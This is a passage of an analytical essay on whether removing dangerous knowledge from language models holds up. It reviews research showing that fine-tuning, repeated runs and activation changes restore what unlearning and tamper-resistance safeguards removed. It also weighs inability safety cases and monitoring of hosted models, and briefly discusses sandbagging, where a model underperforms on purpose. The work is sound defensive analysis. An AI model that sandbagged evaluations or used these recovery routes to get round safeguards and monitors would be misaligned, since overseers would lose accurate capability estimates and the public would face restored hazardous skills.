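The main result would be the number of steps the filtered model needs divided by the number the unfiltered model needs. In an invented example, the unfiltered model needs 20 steps with either kind of feedback, while the filtered model needs 300 with error messages and 6,000 with verdicts alone. Removal would then have increased the steps needed 15-fold with error messages and 300-fold with verdicts alone. If the unlearned model needed far fewer steps than the filtered one, knowledge of Lisp probably remained in its weights.

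The batches would imitate a laboratory, where an agent can start many experiments at once but has to wait for the results. An agent that may submit 50 programs in each of 20 rounds can run 1,000 experiments but has only 20 chances to learn from the results. Comparing it with an agent that submits 1,000 programs one at a time would separate the number of experiments needed to learn from the time needed.

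Some runs would never reach 80%. Leaving them out would understate the number of interactions needed, so the researchers should report the share of runs that succeed within each budget instead of an average over the successful ones. They should also run each model many times, because luck strongly affected results near the threshold in the toy world.

Lisp shares many ideas with languages the filtered model would still know, so the result might understate how many interactions a model needs to relearn a more isolated subject. The models also have to be good enough to work as agents for hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights and a modest amount of training, would probably give up or repeat themselves long before then. That would make the number of interactions needed seem very large for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge.

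## Why a measured cost overstates the barrier

The true cost of relearning is the cost of the cheapest procedure that works, and experimenters can try only a few procedures. If a team restores a capability for $5,000, that figure is an upper bound on the true cost. If the team spends $5,000 and fails, the result gives no bound, because a method the team did not think of may restore the capability for $50.

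A developer arguing that a model is safe needs a lower bound on the cost of relearning the removed knowledge. Experiments cannot prove one, but failed attempts to recover the knowledge are more convincing evidence when they were varied and skilled. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, borrow the structural engineering rule of testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. OpenAI did something similar before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. A developer's failed attempts are stronger evidence than most outsiders' because it has more compute and expertise, but its interest in releasing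 the model also gives it a reason to stop looking early.

### Safeguards that failed a second test

People who build safeguards often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Earlier research cited in *TamperBench* (2026) found that when outsiders test the same kinds of safeguard, the best last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* itself tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and safeguards added after pretraining mostly failed.

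Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how such a gap can arise. They retested two safeguards on the models their inventors had published. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) first unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to hold up under the tests the paper considered, which were 28 variants of fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps.

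Qi and colleagues repeated three of the 28 attacks on TAR with the original code and settings, running each five times and changing only the random seed. Originally, two of the three had left the model's score on hazardous biology at about chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original figures fell within the range of the repeats, so they were probably accurate reports of single runs. RepNoise failed in the same way. Using standard training software and slightly different settings then made the attacks on TAR more reliable.

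Anyone restoring a capability can run the training again after a bad result. If a run costs $50 and one in five succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $250, however poor the average run is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example, using a harmfulness score on which lower is better. One test compared two methods, RepNoise and BECON, over three runs each. RepNoise scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, and BECON scored between 32.9 and 34.3. RepNoise looks far better on the first run and slightly better on average, at 32.7 against 33.4. But an attacker who can keep the most harmful of three models gets a score of 46.2 against RepNoise and 34.3 against BECON.

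Testing many kinds of attack matters as much as repeating one. Che and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five ways of searching for a prompt and six ways of altering the model's weights or activations. The table gives WMDP biology scores for four of the methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) is another unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best alteration of the model |
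|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking was nearly unbreakable. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR seems to be the exception, though it impaired the model's fluency. However, Qi and colleagues had already restored the published TAR model to more than 60%. The two teams may have tested different versions of TAR. If they tested the same version, Che and colleagues tried 11 kinds of attack and still missed one that worked.

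Some evidence suggests that testers don't have to try every attack. In the same experiments, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, so a few well-chosen attacks might predict the success of many others. Fine-tuning also generally recovered more than the best prompts did, which makes it a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts could recover. However, the patterns describe only the attacks in the study and might not predict the success of one that works on a different principle.

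In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found a more effective attack on image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of pictures. Ordinary retraining on a few of the forgotten pictures mostly failed to restore the class, and where it worked, it badly damaged the classifier's other abilities. But pictures from the forgotten class still clustered together inside the classifier. A method that used those clusters restored the class from a handful of pictures, sometimes only one, and lowered accuracy on the other classes by no more than 1%. Ha, Park and Yoon write that the failure of the earlier attacks "does not imply safety".

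The cheapest way to recover removed knowledge may not involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run an open-weight model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations for much less than the cost of retraining it. A barrier of 10,000 training steps would then offer little protection, because an attacker might not need to retrain the model.

### Training a model to resist retraining

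Some developers try to raise the cost of relearning directly by training a model to resist it. This could succeed by removing knowledge or by blocking the kind of retraining the developers expected.

TAR seems to have made fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that the model's error jumped in the first few steps of fine-tuning under the settings that TAR resisted. The safeguard had made the start of training unstable, and more stable training avoided the problem. Training on text outside the forget domain also restored much of the model's hazardous biology score, which should not happen if the knowledge is gone.

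Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use a technique called sharpness-aware minimization. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights at which the forget loss is low. This method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the most damaging small change:

minimise over θ: [ the largest forget loss at θ + δ, for any change δ of size at most ρ ] + λ × retain loss at θ

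Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets how much the retain domain counts. The change δ represents an attacker's retraining. Finding the worst δ exactly would be slow, so the method approximates it by moving a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

In tests on Zephyr-7B, unlearning with NPO reduced the hazardous biology score to 26%, with or without the new technique. Retraining once on 20 examples raised the score to 43% without the technique and 30% with it. With 40 examples the scores were 61% and 50%, and with 60 they were 63% and 55%. With a recovery threshold of 50%, the technique increased the number of examples needed by fewer than 20.

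Much of this is because the method protects only against weight changes up to a size limit, ρ, and longer retraining can move the weights further. Fan and colleagues found that a much larger ρ interfered with unlearning. In another team's held-out tests, adding the technique to NPO made no difference in cybersecurity. The score returned to 57.7%, close to the original model's 57.6%.

Those tests come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who propose a method of their own. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along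 direction k that T steps of retraining reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse to the same degree. Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so that the unlearning acts mainly on the others.

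The table shows scores on held-out questions for Llama 3.1 8B. MLP breaking is an unlearning method that scrambles the outputs of one part of each layer. CIR is an earlier technique that filters the dominant components out of each weight update.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
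| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU adds a smaller but useful amount. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to about 64.5%. Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for their method, in which they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The scores still stayed below 29%. An attacker who had the original model would not need to restore the unlearned one, but this test was harder than those most developers run on their own safeguards.

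It is unclear whether the knowledge is gone, because the held-out test misses facts that the unlearning hid individually. Xiao and colleagues say that the minor components store information specific to individual examples, so their method may well hide facts this way. Researchers could check by retraining the model directly on the missing facts and comparing its learning speed with that of a never-trained reference. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and reduced numerical precision to future work.

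### Scores that mislead

A measured relearning cost also depends on the test used to detect when the capability has returned. Some faults in tests make a barrier look weaker than it is. A filtered model that learned only to choose the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions. It would seem to have closed 84% of the gap between guessing and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which scored about 50%.

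O'Brien and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this. When they altered their filtered models' activations, scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. They suspect the models got better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning any biology.

Other faults make removal look deeper than it is. The first published TAR model scored 25% on hazardous biology in the standard format, which checks only which answer letter the model rates most likely. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people and another model read the full answers. The score rose above 45% without any retraining. The model had partly lost the ability to pick the right letter but could still give the right answer.

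TAR's inventors released a second version that fixed this, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A low biology score from a model this damaged is weak evidence that it has lost biology knowledge in particular.

An average can hide the part of a result that matters most. The main table in the TAR paper gave the mean over all 28 attacks. Only two used a common, inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and those two broke the safeguard. An average over questions can also hide what matters. Suppose only 20 of WMDP's roughly 1,270 biology questions concern knowledge that a particular weapon-maker lacks. A model that went from guessing on those 20 to answering them all correctly would gain about 15 right answers,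 which would raise its overall score by 1.2 percentage points. Most researchers would attribute that to chance.

A model might also sandbag, meaning that it does badly on purpose. Researchers study this with password-locked models, which they train to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. The relearning cost for a sandbagging model is zero, because it already has the capability and could show it whenever its behaviour changed. Fine-tuning on correct answers may reveal the capability. Reinforcement learning is a less reliable check, because a model that avoids succeeding produces nothing to reward, so the run would look the same as one on a model that lacks the capability.

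### How long a price lasts

Even an accurate cost goes out of date. If restoring a capability costs B today and the price falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost B / rᵗ after t years. The barrier stops someone with a budget of b until that price reaches b, so it lasts

t = ln(B / b) / ln(r) years

If the price falls to a third of its value each year, a $1 million barrier comes within a $10,000 budget after ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If B is already below b, as with the filtered models tested so far, the barrier does not stop that person today.

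The answer depends heavily on r. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that AI chip performance per dollar had grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Better training methods also reduce the compute needed. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of two to six each year for the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six, and a higher one of nine for the most efficient models, with a range of 3 to 40.

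| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor r | Years for $1 million to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.49 | 11.5 |
| The worked example | 3 | 4.2 |
| Chips and training methods (at six times a year) | 8.9 | 2.1 |

The row that applies depends on how someone restores the capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Neither gain helps someone who retrains a finished model, because its design and size are already fixed. The paper also found much smaller gains in small training runs, perhaps only 20-fold over ten years. For fine-tuning a particular model, the chip-only rate is probably closer to the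 truth, with some allowance for better fine-tuning methods.

But an attacker can also train a new model without the safeguard, and the price of doing so falls faster. The genome model *Evo 2* cost about $10 million to train, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose a safeguard made it cost $1 million to restore the model's missing knowledge of viruses. If the price of retraining fell only because chips improved, the safeguard would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for 11.5 years. But at the combined rate, training an equivalent model from scratch would cost less than retraining after 1.3 years and less than $10,000 after 3.2 years. The safeguard would then delay that attacker by about three years. The combined rate comes from general-purpose language models and may be too fast for a genome model, but training from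 scratch still limits how long any safeguard can last.

Turning the formula round gives the barrier a developer needs today to keep the price above b for T years:

B = b × rᵀ

Keeping it above $10,000 for three years takes about $33,000 if only chips improve and about $7 million at the combined rate. The forum post uses a middle rate of 4.2, which gives about $740,000. Its estimate for fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model is about $200, so it asks whether larger models could make up the difference. It assumes that the cost grows with the number of weights N as

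cost = $200 × (N / 7 billion)ᵏ

For the cost of relearning to stay above $10,000 for three years in a model of 70 billion weights, k would have to be about 2.1, even if prices fell only 1.4-fold a year. Maiwald and colleagues' results for their two largest protein models imply a k of only 0.7 to 1.2. Two sizes of one kind of model are weak evidence, but they suggest that size alone won't keep the cost above $10,000 for that long.

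Looking things up and learning by trial also get cheaper, because both consist mostly of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a $1 million barrier would fall to $10,000 in two to three years, and sooner if agents also needed fewer attempts, as their recent progress on TasteVal suggests they will. Laboratory materials and waiting time would not get cheaper at the same rate.

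### Paying once and copying

The formula compares the barrier with one person's budget, but only one person has to pay to restore the model. The restored weights are an ordinary file that anyone can copy, so if somebody spends $1 million and publishes them, the next user pays almost nothing. The barrier should therefore be compared with the largest budget among all the people who might restore the model and share it.

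People who retrain a filtered model and release it need not intend any harm. A vaccine laboratory might retrain one on virology for its own research and publish the weights so that others could check its results. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. Removing refusals is cheap, so this doesn't show that people would give away a model that cost them $1 million to retrain. They might keep it or sell it. Still, a high price reduces the number of people who could make the first copy, but it doesn't protect against those who receive it.

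People can also copy agents' notes as easily as they can copy weights, and a user who has the notes can skip most of the searching.

### Work factors and burglary ratings

Computer security has long used a similar measure called the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. Designers compare it with the resources of likely attackers. Finding an n-bit cipher key by trying keys one at a time takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses on average. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a designer can offset a halving in the price of computing by adding one bit. By contrast, a developer removing knowledge from a model can't count on doubling the cost of relearning by filtering twice as hard, and can't strengthen the model at all once people have downloaded it.

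A cipher's work factor also measures only the effort the best known attack requires, and a better attack can suddenly lower it. Cryptographers trust a cipher more after many outsiders have tried for years to break it and failed. Few removal methods get that much outside testing before a newer model replaces the one they protect.

Qi and colleagues suggest making more modest claims, like the burglary ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A comparable claim about a filtered model would be limited to the tools, effort and date of the test. For example, it could state that in 2025, four fine-tuning runs of about 10,000 steps on a named collection of 24,453 biology papers failed to bring the model up to the unfiltered model's score.

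A safe's rating is a poor comparison for a downloaded model. Fifteen minutes of delay is useful in a safe because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar finishes. A person with a downloaded model has no such deadline and can work on it in private for months, practise on as many copies as they like and start again after every failure. They can also share the restored model with everyone, whereas a burglar who opens one safe still has to break into each of the others of the same make. The comparison works much better for a hosted model with a fine-tuning service, because the provider can watch what customers train on and close an account during the attempt.

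## What an inability claim can rest on when the system can learn

A burglary rating describes how long a safe resisted attack in a test, and the buyer still has to decide whether fifteen minutes is long enough. Someone must likewise decide whether a relearning cost is high enough, since $1,000 would stop some people and not others. The best-known inability arguments mostly leave out this judgement because they are about what a system can do around the time of its release.

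### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues build an inability argument from six claims:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those plans. A system that fails the tasks could not carry out the plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
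4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever capability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, throughout the deployment window, the period the argument covers.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to stand in for real users and systems.

When knowledge has been removed, the claims about fine-tuning and later learning are the hardest to support. Testers fine-tune the system to expose capabilities it might be hiding, so Clymer and colleagues ask whether it can learn the proxy tasks quickly. But the system can also learn new capabilities during fine-tuning, and one that fails after 100 steps may pass after 10,000. The argument therefore needs a numerical limit for "quickly", and the choice of limit can decide whether the argument succeeds.

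Clymer and colleagues warn that a system that cannot help develop a biological weapon might infer the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the weights are public, people could also teach it on purpose. The paper describes two remedies. Developers can keep testing the system after release, which works only if the weights stay secure, or they can forecast its capabilities and show a margin of safety, meaning that the system is still far from being dangerous.

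To measure the margin, developers would test the system on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. These tests can mislead when the developer has removed knowledge. A filtered model may fail even easy virology questions and so appear to have a wide margin, but Maiwald and colleagues brought filtered protein models level with unfiltered ones for less than $80. The paper's example of a system with a wide margin is GPT-2, an early language model that lacks almost everything a weapon-maker would want from an assistant. Making it dangerous would take about as much work as building a new model. A filtered version of a strong model lacks only one subject, so the cost of teaching it that subject is a better measure of its margin than its test score.

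Clymer and colleagues classify filtering and unlearning as a control argument, not an inability argument. In this argument, the developer removes dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the system has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. Clymer and colleagues rate the approach as weak to moderate at best, because many ways of getting around restraints, such as persuading a person to help, require no particular facts.

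### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* works out an inability argument for hacking in more detail. It starts from the objective that a system should pose no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps a person with some technical background but no security expertise to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that this person, with the system's help, performs no better than a cybersecurity apprentice.

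The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer sets a score that corresponds to an apprentice's skill and tests whether the AI system can help someone reach it. The template begins with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that an AI system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

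This is more specific than a general claim of inability because it names the attacker. The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. One is that a well-resourced attacker, such as a state, may have better training data than the evaluators, for example a private database of software vulnerabilities. The evaluators' fine-tuning would then understate what the attacker could achieve. The suggested remedy is a threshold cautious enough that a somewhat better real-world result would still not be dangerous.

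Another defeater is that monitoring may not catch harm from copies of an open model in time. The template includes an emergency plan for taking the system offline, but a developer can't take published weights offline. It says that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight, but its worked example doesn't specify how much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes an earlier sketch of an inability case and warns that it may not be sufficient or sound even for near-future systems.

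### Safety at release and over a lifetime

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this work from the standpoint of safety engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in many fields now start one when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. The paper argues that AI safety cases instead present a system as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step in that process.

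They also object that the cyber template gives no argument connecting its evidence, such as a monitoring plan, to the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The objection is fair, because a monitoring plan shows that the developer might notice a new kind of attack, not that the system could not help with one.

The broader criticism is partly overstated. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case and to revoke its approval if new evidence undermines it, and the cyber template includes a procedure for revising the case. However, neither makes much use of how the developer built the system. A developer that filtered the training data could argue from what the model was trained on as well as from the capability tests it failed. Feakins and colleagues mention changing pretraining to limit weapons knowledge as the kind of decision a safety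 case should cover.

Their approach has its own difficulty with open-weight models. It assumes that someone remains responsible for the system until its retirement, but nobody can retire a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Why an unlimited claim fails

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Taken literally, this is false of any model that people can retrain. Someone could modify the model by training it on everything the developer left out or by replacing its weights with those of a more dangerous model, or could use it with the missing instructions pasted into the prompt.

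Taken literally, the claim that a model cannot gain a dangerous capability is false even of GPT-2. Nobody regards GPT-2 as a threat, because modifying it would be no easier than starting with something else. That judgment is about relative effort, so it can change as other models become available.

Clymer and colleagues avoid the literal version of the claim by limiting it to realistic settings and a deployment window. But they don't specify in its standard form who might modify the system or with what resources. In their analogy, the robber cannot steal the diamond because the robber is an infant. That argument is sound for a few years, provided nobody helps the infant get the diamond.

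### A claim with limits

A claim that could be true of a system that learns would say:

Party P, with budget b and data D, cannot bring system S to capability K within time T.

The system includes the model's tools, memory and surrounding software as well as its weights. The budget covers labour and equipment as well as computing, and K needs a test and a recovery threshold. The claim supports a conclusion about safety if five premises are true:

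1. Causing the harm requires K.
2. The cheapest route from S to K costs at least c.
3. P has less than c, counting data and skill as well as money.
4. The facts about cost and means stay true until T.
5. If P made progress towards K, someone able to stop it would notice in time.

If the first four premises are true, P cannot cause the harm with S before T. The premise about noticing is a backup in case one of them is wrong. If each of the four has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 19%. If the developer would notice and stop nine out of ten attempts that exploit the mistake, the chance of an uncaught failure falls to about 1.9%, but for published weights it stays at 19%.

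The chance of a catastrophe is lower than either figure, because someone also has to try to cause one and succeed. Still, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment window, so a developer would need to be very confident in these premises or have other safeguards. The cyber template treats its claims as either true or false, but suggests that future versions attach probabilities to them.

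### Objections to the premises

The harm may not require K. Developers choose K by thinking of ways to cause the harm, and an attacker may think of another way that doesn't need K. The premise that the harm requires K is most plausible when K consists of specific facts that every plan needs and nobody could guess. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that is impossible without some knowledge of the target server's operating system, however capable the attacker is. General skills such as programming are a poor choice for K, because people can combine them in too many ways and the developer usually wants the system to keep them.

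Experiments cannot prove the minimum relearning cost that the cost premise requires, but developers can claim a figure far below what they tested. If skilled teams spent $1 million on varied attempts and all of them failed, a claim that relearning costs at least $50,000 would leave a 20-fold margin for methods they missed. The size of the margin is a judgement, but using one is better than treating the amount spent on the largest failed attempt as the minimum cost.

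An inability claim is also stronger if the testers want to prove the developer wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases began as a proposed replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. With or without a risk case, a team that profits from the release should not be the only one trying to restore the knowledge it removed.

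A developer cannot choose its attackers, so it should make a separate claim for each kind of party, not just for one with a small budget. A claim about a lone novice can be true even if the same claim about a state is false, and a state with its own experts and models probably gains less from the system anyway. Separate claims are less useful when the weights are published, because P then has to include anyone who might restore the removed knowledge and share the model.

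Barriers also weaken as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, and nobody can forecast this precisely. A provider of a hosted model can choose a short T and renew the claim after new tests, but a developer that publishes weights can't renew its claim, so the first one has to cover the whole period in which the model would be useful to an attacker. That period may not be very long, because it ends when people can get K more cheaply elsewhere, although by then the harm may be easier to cause.

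The premise about noticing fails completely when people retrain a model on their own computers. Even with a hosted system, the cyber template warns that harm could come faster than monitors can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The premise holds only if

time to notice + time to respond < time to reach K

On a hosted fine-tuning service, a run of ten GPU-hours, roughly the longest that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models, takes about 75 minutes on eight GPUs. A weekly review of customers' training jobs would come far too late, so the provider would have to screen the data before a job starts.

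### The price of the alternatives

Even an accurate relearning cost says little about risk until someone compares it with the cost of getting K in another way. An attacker could start from another available model, or use no model and rely on textbooks and hired experts. If the cheapest alternative costs a, then once the system is available the attacker pays

the smaller of c and a

The invented examples below show what this means for a release.

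| Relearning cost c | Cheapest alternative a | Attacker's cost after release | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100,000 | $50 | Cost falls 2,000-fold |
| $30,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | Cost falls about threefold |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| $50 | $20 | $20 | None |

This adds a sixth premise to the argument, that relearning costs at least as much as the cheapest alternative. If it doesn't, the release makes the harm cheaper to cause. Once it does, raising the relearning cost further makes no difference, because attackers will use the alternative. In the last row, an attacker could already get K for $20, so neither the release nor the filter changes the danger.

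The cyber template uses a similar comparison when it suggests measuring what a non-expert could do with internet search alone. *A Structured Approach* calls this marginal reasoning, in which a developer argues that a system is no worse than some baseline. It notes that such an argument relies more on statistical inference than on deduction. The argument can also succeed when the baseline is dangerous, so a developer could make it correctly and still release a system that helps someone cause serious harm.

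The baseline has to give the attacker the same freedom as an open model. A hosted model may be able to do more than an open one, but its provider can screen requests and close accounts. If getting a hosted model to help with an attack requires stolen accounts and weeks of work on jailbreaks, that money and time belong in a. A developer can't justify publishing weights simply by pointing to a more capable hosted model.

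The baseline of what open-weight models can do also changes. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports on a comparison of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. On 70 narrow tests, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on long tasks. If closed models have a hacking skill that no open model has today, a claim that relies on the lack of an open alternative could become outdated within months.

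### The same claim in three settings

Suppose a developer filters virology knowledge out of a model and claims that a novice cannot restore that knowledge within a year. How convincing the claim is depends on how people can use the model.

If the weights are public, an inability claim depends almost entirely on the cost premise, because nobody will notice private retraining. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models cost roughly $50 in computing and fell short of full recovery. That gives some support to the claim that a person with $20 could not restore the knowledge, but none to the same claim about a person with $1,000, which is the kind of budget a safety argument would have to consider. The claim about the larger budget could still be true if the necessary data were unavailable, so the developer would have to argue that the data is hard to get and that restoring this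 model is no cheaper than using another one.

If the provider hosts the model and offers no fine-tuning, a user's computing budget hardly matters. The user can still paste the missing text into the prompt, so the claim rests mainly on the user not having that text or not being able to recognise it. This is plausible for a novice but much less so for a trained virologist, who may not need the model. The provider also has to keep the weights secure, because a thief could fine-tune the model, as in the previous case. But the provider can retest the model regularly and correct or withdraw it if the claim stops being true.

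A hosted agent with search and memory can find the missing text itself, so the user's ignorance is no longer much of an obstacle. If many users share the agent's memory, a novice can even benefit from an expert's earlier searches. An inability claim about such an agent therefore depends mostly on whether its host would notice it relearning the removed knowledge.

A filtered model has to search for a removed fact, open a page or run a test, and the provider can log and screen those steps. An unfiltered model can recall the same fact without any visible action. Filtering could therefore make monitoring more effective even if it barely raises the cost of an answer.

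The longer a task takes, the more time the provider has to stop the agent from relearning. An agent may look up a single fact in under a minute, so the provider has to block the search or accept that it will be too late. If the agent needs 300 steps of ten seconds each, the provider has 50 minutes, and an automatic check every 20 steps would give it many chances to intervene. Checks for relearning, which Clymer and colleagues suggest for a model's weights, should also cover the agent's memory, because a test with the memory switched off could miss everything the agent has learned since its release.

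### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided an unusually direct test of these ideas with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding.

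*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains why Moonshot did this. The model had steadily improved at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

The company then compared two versions of the model on an in-house test. Each task gave the model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

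The cuts had a real but small effect. Post-training raised the score over Kimi K3 by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, or 83% as much. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from something other than the data Moonshot removed, presumably general skill at coding and long tasks. This is the problem with choosing a general skill as K, because Moonshot couldn't remove what was left without making the model worse at the work Moonshot sells it for.

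Extra attempts might make up for much of the difference. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%. The released model would exceed 90.5% with five attempts per task instead of three. It would probably need more than five in practice, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may take many more attempts. But a gap in scores after three attempts does little to stop someone who can run the model as often as they like.

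None of the three accounts of the release reports a test of whether retraining restores the lost skill, and no such test seems to have appeared since. Computing prices give only a rough idea of what retraining would cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier. At the prices used earlier, fine-tuning a model of that size on 305 million tokens, the length of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs, would cost about $17,000 if every weight were active on every token. The figure would be lower in practice because this type of model uses only some of its weights at a time. Nobody has shown that a run of that length would restore the skill, and reinforcement learning on security tasks would have different costs.

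AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a more modest position than claiming that the model was unable to help with cyberattacks, which Moonshot did not claim. Maier reports that Moonshot also ranked the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Moonshot's own scores give some support to the modest aim. Without the data removal, its model would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the filtered model scored lower. The natural recovery threshold for Moonshot's claim is therefore DeepSeek's score of 85.7%, which is only halfway from the filtered score to the unfiltered one. Someone who wanted that score could download DeepSeek's model instead of retraining Moonshot's. On this test, the availability of DeepSeek's model supports Moonshot's argument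 more than the data removal does.

The comparison with closed models is weaker, because their providers can monitor use and change safeguards. A rule that keeps open models three months behind closed models also only delays what open models can do, without limiting it, since closed models keep improving and the rule would let open models follow them to any level.

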